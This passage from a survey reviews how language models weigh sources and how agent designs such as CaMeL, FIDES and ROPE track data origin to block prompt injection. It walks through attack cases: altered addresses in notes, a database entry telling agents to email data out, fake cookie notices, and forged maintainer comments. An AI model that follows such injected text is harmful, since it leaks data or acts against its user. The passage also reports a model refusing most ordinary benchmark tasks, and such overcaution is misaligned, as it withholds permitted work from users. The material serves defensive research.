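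The cause of the main effect is also unsettled. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would change the model's parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient of each new definition with the gradients of the questions about the same alias, before the model had trained on either. The gradients were more alike when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning such a definition would also move the model towards the right answers. Training on larger batches weakened the effect, as this account predicts, but also made the model worse at everything else.

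Probes of the model's activations while it answered could not detect which tag an alias's definition had carried. This suggests that the tag had its effect earlier, when the model learned the definition, and that the model doesn't recall the source and then decide whether to believe it. Asking the model why it believes something would therefore probably not reveal the source.

The effect first appeared in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The researchers reproduced it on Llama-2-7B and other models, but only with artificial data, and they propose testing it with real training data next. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as the model inferring from its training data how reliable each source is. It also credits a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues with a similar finding.

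"Reliable" here means only that a source agreed with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could also treat a conspiracy theory as reliable if enough other pages seemed to support it.

### Credibility labels in the prompt

A developer can also label each document's credibility and train the model to use the labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of high, medium or low credibility before each retrieved document. Existing models mostly made little use of the labels, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on about 15,000 examples. For each example, they gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer and had it write an explanation that referred to the documents' credibility.

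For testing, they calculated the labels from three things. Let *R* be a document's relevance to the question on a scale from 1 to 3, *T* its age when the question is asked, *h* the age at which it starts to go out of date, and *S* the reliability of its source, also from 1 to 3. Then

credibility = min( max(*R* − ⌊*T*/*h*⌋, 1), *S* )

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A document therefore needs to be relevant, recent and from a good source to get a high label. A low label doesn't reveal which of the three it lacked.

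The table shows the share of correct answers on two of the tests. In the first, 80% of the articles were outdated or irrelevant, and in the second, 75% were fake.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Questions about recent events | Questions with fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no labels | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| Original, with labels | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the same questions without labels, tested with labels | 58.9% | 38.3% |
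| Fine-tuned with labels and explanations, tested with labels | 82.6% | 44.2% |

Most of the improvement on fake news came from fine-tuning of any kind, and the credibility training added about six points. The labels may not account for all of those points, because the version in the third row was also trained on plain answers instead of explanations. The gain on recent events is much larger and harder to attribute to anything other than the labels.

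The training labels reflected only relevance, but the fine-tuned models also used labels based on a document's age or publisher. They had apparently learned to defer to the label, whatever it measured. This makes the method flexible, but the answers then depend heavily on whoever assigns the labels. When Pan and colleagues replaced the retrieval program's labels with perfect ones, the 7B model's score rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points on three tests, and from 34.0% to 62.6% on the test with the most distracting documents.

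Pan and colleagues argue against simply removing documents labeled low-credibility, because the labels can be wrong. Their model did better than others that received only the remaining documents, but those models lacked its training. On fake news, the version fine-tuned without labels scored 40.8% after the low-credibility documents were removed, not far below their model's 44.2%.

### Training against repetition

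The models that Schuster and colleagues tested believed a weak source over a government office once its claim appeared twice, and a prompt warning against repetition usually didn't fix this. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to ignore the repetition by using the model as its own teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy, and the student is the same model with a small set of adjustable parameters. Each training example has two versions, a prompt *u* in which two sources disagree and a prompt *r* that repeats one of the two tables. Training minimises

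*L* = λ KL(*T*(*u*) ‖ *S*(*u*)) + (1 − λ) KL(*T*(*u*) ‖ *S*(*r*))

where *T* and *S* are the answer probabilities of the teacher and student, and KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The first term keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's when nothing is repeated. The second pushes the student to answer the repeated version as the teacher answered the plain one. With λ = 0.2, the second term counts four times as much. A short final stage used the first term alone.

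The training examples came from only 12 fictional entities and used newspapers and named people as sources. The researchers tested the student model on 361 other entities, with government offices and social media users as sources. They also added a prompt about credibility, so the results reflect the combined effect of the training and the prompt.

Before training, repeating a claim with no source shifted the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points when the rival claim came from a government office. After training, the shift was 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government office fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, about 72.5% of its original strength. These figures imply that the model used to prefer the repeated claim by about 16 points and now prefers the government office's claim by about 12. Against social media users, the shift fell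 from 33.2 to 7.2 points, which leaves the government office barely ahead.

The method preserves the teacher's ranking of sources whether or not that ranking is sensible. It also teaches only half of what the probability standard requires, because the second table in every training example is a copy. The model is never trained to give extra weight to a second source that reached the same answer independently. An experiment that included both copied and independent agreement would show whether training can teach the difference.

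### A source as a shortcut for quality

Training can create a preference for a source even when every example rewards the right choice. Song and colleagues gave three small open models pairs of products labelled with invented shops, and used direct preference optimization to train them to choose the product that better met a shopper's request. A particular shop sold the better product in 20%, 50% or 80% of the 5,000 pairs, depending on the version of the training data. They then tested the models on pairs in which both products met the request equally well.

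| Share of training pairs in which the shop had the better product | How often the models chose that shop between equal products |
|---|---|
| No training | About 50% |
| 50% | About 50% |
| 80% | 70% to 75% |
| 20% | 25% to 29% |

A model could have answered every training pair correctly by reading the product descriptions. The shop's name was an easier clue that worked most of the time, and the models also learned to use it.

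This is much the same learning that Krasheninnikov and colleagues observed, since in both cases the model gives a meaningless name more or less weight based on its record. That learning was useful in their experiment because the model had no other way to check a new definition, whereas in the shop experiment the text included the evidence.

Balanced data can also weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs of equally good products. After training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the rate fell to between 18% and 25%, so overcorrecting creates the opposite bias. Developers would also have to know which sources to balance, and a real training set contains far more sources than these four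 shops.

### Turning down attention to weak documents

Other methods leave the model's parameters alone and act while it answers. Inside a model, components called attention heads determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, reduce the attention that some of these heads give to documents with low credibility scores. If a document's score is *s*, and the lowest and highest scores in the prompt are *s*_min and *s*_max, the method multiplies the attention to that document's tokens by

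(*s* − *s*_min) / (*s*_max − *s*_min)

and then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. To choose the heads, the researchers took 100 questions with one false document each. They measured how much the probability of the wrong answer fell when a single head ignored that document, and picked the heads with the largest effect.

With four genuine documents, Llama2-13B answered 62.5% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. Adding one false document cut its accuracy to 28.0%, and stating the documents' credibility scores in the prompt lowered it further, to 23.1%. Adjusting the model's attention according to the scores raised accuracy to 59.9%. The credibility scores in this test were perfect, but the method also outperformed the alternatives when GPT-3.5 assigned the scores.

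On another set of questions, the model did better with the false document and adjusted attention (33.6%) than with genuine documents alone (28.9%). Deng and colleagues think this is because some of the false documents named the right answer while denying it. This makes the method look somewhat more effective than it would be against false documents that never mention the right answer.

The formula always gives the lowest-scoring document a weight of zero in the chosen heads, however good the document is. If four documents score 10 and a fifth scores 9, the fifth gets no attention from those heads. Using the formula also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

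### Estimating reliability without labels

Somebody still has to supply the scores. In their tests, Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake because they had produced them, and Deng and colleagues assume that good scores are available. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, instead estimate reliability from how often sources agree. Their system retrieves documents from each source separately and has a model answer the same question from each one's documents. It then repeats two steps:

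1. It takes a weighted vote on each question, starting with equal weights, and treats the winning answer as correct.
2. It sets each source's estimated reliability *w* to the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out questions it couldn't answer. The source's new weight is *v* = *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources.

A source gains weight when its claims often match the winning ones, which can change which claims win the next round. The loop stops when the weights settle.

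In one example, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* begins. Three of six sources have an answer. Two of them, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, give November 2018, and the third, with a reliability of 0.89, gives November 2017. A plain vote results in 2018, but the weighted vote results in the correct year, 2017, with a total of 4.34 against 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 for 2018.

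Querying every source is slow, so the system consults only the four most reliable ones that have relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the amount of text the model processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimation on two politicians and a social media account. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and checked it against Google News. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, close to the rates of 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 that fact-checking had established. The politicians' rates cover only the claims that PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, chose to examine. The search results may also have included published fact-checks, which would make the task easier.

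Using agreement as evidence works only if sources don't share their mistakes. Suppose three of five sites copy the same false stories, and the other two independently report the truth. The false answer wins the first vote on every question by three to two. The copying sites then get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 4, while the accurate ones get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, and further rounds give the same result. *CrEst* (2025), which scores each document by how similar its content is to the others, seems to have the same weakness. To avoid this, a system would need to detect copies before counting votes.

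### When a good source is wrong

A reliability score summarises a source's past, so it is least helpful when a trusted source suddenly changes. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a hacked account, which would keep its old weight until the next update. In a system with five sources, an account with a reliability of 0.95 has a weight of 3.75. Two sources with a reliability of 0.5 have a combined weight of only 3, so the hacked account would outweigh them if they contradicted it.

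The methods differ in how easily a model could recover from such an error. A credibility label leaves the whole document in the prompt, so the model can still detect when a "high" document contradicts itself or everything else the model has read. Reducing attention makes this harder because the chosen heads may no longer use the correct document. If the model absorbed the error in training, the source may not be in the prompt at all.

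A single score per source also ignores that a source can be more reliable on some subjects than on others. In the invoicing project, a maintainer's good record on the code would also make the model more likely to believe their comment about the bank's calendar. Cross-checking would help little, since few people have written about that calendar, and those commenting on the issue may only be repeating the maintainer.

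## Tracking origin outside the model

Training changes how likely a model is to treat text according to its source, but the model still has to identify the source correctly and act on it. A label in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will do either. An attacker may imitate the label, or the model may give it too little weight. In Liao and colleagues' tests, sentences marked as untrusted kept about half their influence. The surrounding software can instead record where each value came from, in a place the model can't write to, and check that record before carrying out an action. An attacker may still fool the model into proposing a harmful action, but the software can refuse to run it.

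### Who reads the label

Software can label a message's origin and still leave the model to act on the label. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at Maiti's healthcare technology company. The framework that runs them wraps every incoming message in a record of the sender's identity, the channel and the time. A standing instruction tells the model to rely only on this record to identify the sender. This responds to a known attack in which an outsider took control of an agent by changing their display name to match the owner's.

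Outsiders can't write to the record, so copying a name no longer helps them. But the record reaches the model as text in the prompt, next to whatever the outsider wrote, and Maiti calls this layer the most brittle of the system's four. The other three work regardless of how the model interprets the prompt. One of them blocks network connections to any address that isn't on an approved list.

Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* that such records should be kept away from the model. "Out of band" means that access rights, limits and logs travel through infrastructure that the agent can neither read nor change. The researchers work for Redpanda and demonstrate the company's product with share-trading agents, but they don't measure how well it withstands attacks. When a trading agent looks up a portfolio, a gateway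 between the agent and the data adds the client's identity based on the agent's login. Because the agent doesn't specify the client itself, it can't request another client's holdings even if it is misled.

An external rule can still depend on what the model writes. In the demonstration, orders above a set value go to a person for approval. The platform checks the agent's own estimate against that limit, so an agent that understates the value would skip the approval unless the platform also works out the amount independently. Akidau and colleagues nevertheless write that an agent can't avoid approval by misreporting the value, because the platform makes the comparison.

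### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks values as an agent extracts them from documents and passes them to tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which builds on Willison's earlier proposal. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request without ever seeing retrieved text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. The plan is a short program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter that runs it records which earlier values each new value came from.

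Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker has changed the address in the notes.

1. The privileged model writes the plan from the request alone: find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and marks them as untrusted.
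3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the attacker's address, which the interpreter marks as derived from the notes.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which allows only trusted recipients. The address fails the check, so the system blocks the email or asks the user.

Text hidden in the notes can't add a step, such as deleting files, because the plan was complete before any model read the notes. The system also needs the record of origin. Willison's earlier design had the two models but no such record, and it would have sent the document to the attacker while following the plan exactly. The policy can also block a legitimate email, as it would have if the notes had contained Bob's real address and the system hadn't already known it.

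### Passing labels from one value to the next

This approach is a form of information-flow control, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces back to computer security research in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in FIDES, a Microsoft system. Each value has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A value computed from two others, *a* and *b*, gets the combined label

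label(*f*(*a*, *b*)) = label(*a*) ⊔ label(*b*)

where T ⊔ T = T and every other combination gives U. A second label lists who may read the value, and a combined value keeps only the readers its parts have in common. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before a tool call, FIDES checks these labels against a policy. For example, a policy can require that the recipient of a message come from trusted information but allow untrusted text in the message itself.

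The labels are hard to follow through a language model. Software can trace step by step how an ordinary program handles data, but a model paraphrases, summarises and translates. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives this as a reason older tracking tools don't transfer directly to agents. FIDES treats a model's output as depending on everything in its input. This is safe but pessimistic, since one untrusted web page would make every later decision untrusted.

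FIDES therefore replaces untrusted results with variable names, so the planning model doesn't see their contents. A separate model without tools can answer narrow questions about them, such as whether any email requests a meeting. A policy may let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer, because an answer that short leaves an attacker almost no room for instructions.

### The cost in completed tasks

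In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion. They divided the tools for each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks among several agents under a coordinator. The middle columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
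| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |

With CaMeL on every agent, no model had an attack success rate above 0.5%. Fable 5's completion rates are low because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks. On the other 45, CaMeL lowered its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL lowered its completion rate by 13 points with no measurable security gain. But a structural guarantee is most useful against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and an attacker who adapts might still get past GPT-5.5 without one.

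CaMeL's policies were switched off in these runs, so the table shows the performance lost to planning in advance, without any check on recipients. Most failures occurred because the agent needed a step it could identify only after seeing a tool's result. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a worse result for CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may have affected its score.

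The results for FIDES show how much policy checks can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. An ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 84% of tasks on average across AgentDojo's four settings. Adding policy checks to the same agent stopped every attack, by Costa and colleagues' count, but cut completion to 42%. FIDES with these checks completed 50%. The researchers emphasise this 8-point gain over the ordinary agent with checks, but completion was still 34 points lower than without them.

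Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and following its instructions. Once the agent had read it, the policy blocked the payment, as intended. Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark targets. A company that knew more about its own data might block fewer tasks.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to them. They found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. They also sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. A request to change an address to one given in the prompt leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever can edit the list choose the actions. Without a defence, attacks succeeded most often on such open requests, which are also the ones that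 a plan made from the request alone handles worst.

### Rules that depend on the request

A fixed rule can't distinguish a user who names a payee from one who says the payee is in Alice's email. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a model sets the rules for each task from the user's request and other trusted information before the agent reads any outside text. For a sensitive detail such as the payee, a rule can accept values from the request, a source the user named, or the user's own protected records.

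Software outside the agent then labels each text by evidence such as the authenticated address of an email's sender, regardless of who the text claims to be from. Let *A*(*m*) be the kinds of source that rule *m* accepts, and *C_t*(*a*) the texts from source *a* that the agent has read by step *t*. The software allows a value *v* only if

*v* appears in full in some text *c* ∈ *C_t*(*a*), with *a* ∈ *A*(*m*)

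Ma and colleagues distinguish integrity (nobody could have forged the origin) from authorisation (the user chose that source). An advertisement with a valid digital signature has integrity, but it lacks authorisation if the user never asked for it.

On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without protection and 36.7% with ROPE, while the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 0.3%. Unlike CaMeL, ROPE lets the agent change its plan as it works. But its check shows only that a value came from Alice's email, so if her email contains two account numbers, the check accepts either.

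Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report an even smaller drop in task completion, at most three percentage points on eight benchmarks. PACE checks the origin of the data in a tool call separately from whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. In the version they tested, a call blocked by the origin check can be restored if the request authorises it. They did not test the stricter version to which their full guarantee applies, so the three-point figure may not hold for it.

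### What the labels miss

Labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of some job applications. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator's planning model never received the entry, but its program pasted the summary into a request to a third agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as its user's words and added the email to its plan. The same error occurs when a harness delivers copied text to a subagent as a user message.

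The researchers' solution sends data between agents through a separate channel and forbids any tool output in the instructions. No attack in their tests succeeded against this version, though it lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. It also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. Garby, Gordon and Sands identified this flaw in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

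A correct label doesn't show that the information is true or suits the task. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, with no attacker involved, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinator had fixed its plan in advance, so it carried on with the wrong data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended a different one. The policy allowed this because it lets public reviews reach the user.

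False information can also misdirect an agent that follows a fixed plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and retained up to 57% of leading models' performance. The agents' plans include steps that may be needed, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can't add a step, but an agent following its plan can be tricked by a fake notice inside an advertisement into clicking through to the attacker's site.

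These designs work poorly for the repair in the invoicing project, because the right change depends on code and logs that the agent hasn't read when it plans. If the developer marks the whole repository as trusted, a hostile README gets the same label as the source code. If the developer marks the whole repository as untrusted, a strict policy would make the agent ask before running the README's test command.

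Asking the user for approval has limits. People may tire of constant requests, as the CaMeL paper warns in a passage Willison quotes, and they may see the same false information as the agent. In Redpanda's demonstration, the agent that recommends a trade also writes the rationale for it. If a false market report prompted the trade, an approver who relies on that rationale is misled too. The coding agents that accepted a comment forged in a maintainer's name also repeated that name when they asked for permission. If the approval request took the name from the software's own record, it would show the commenter's real account, but it would not reveal a genuine maintainer's mistake.
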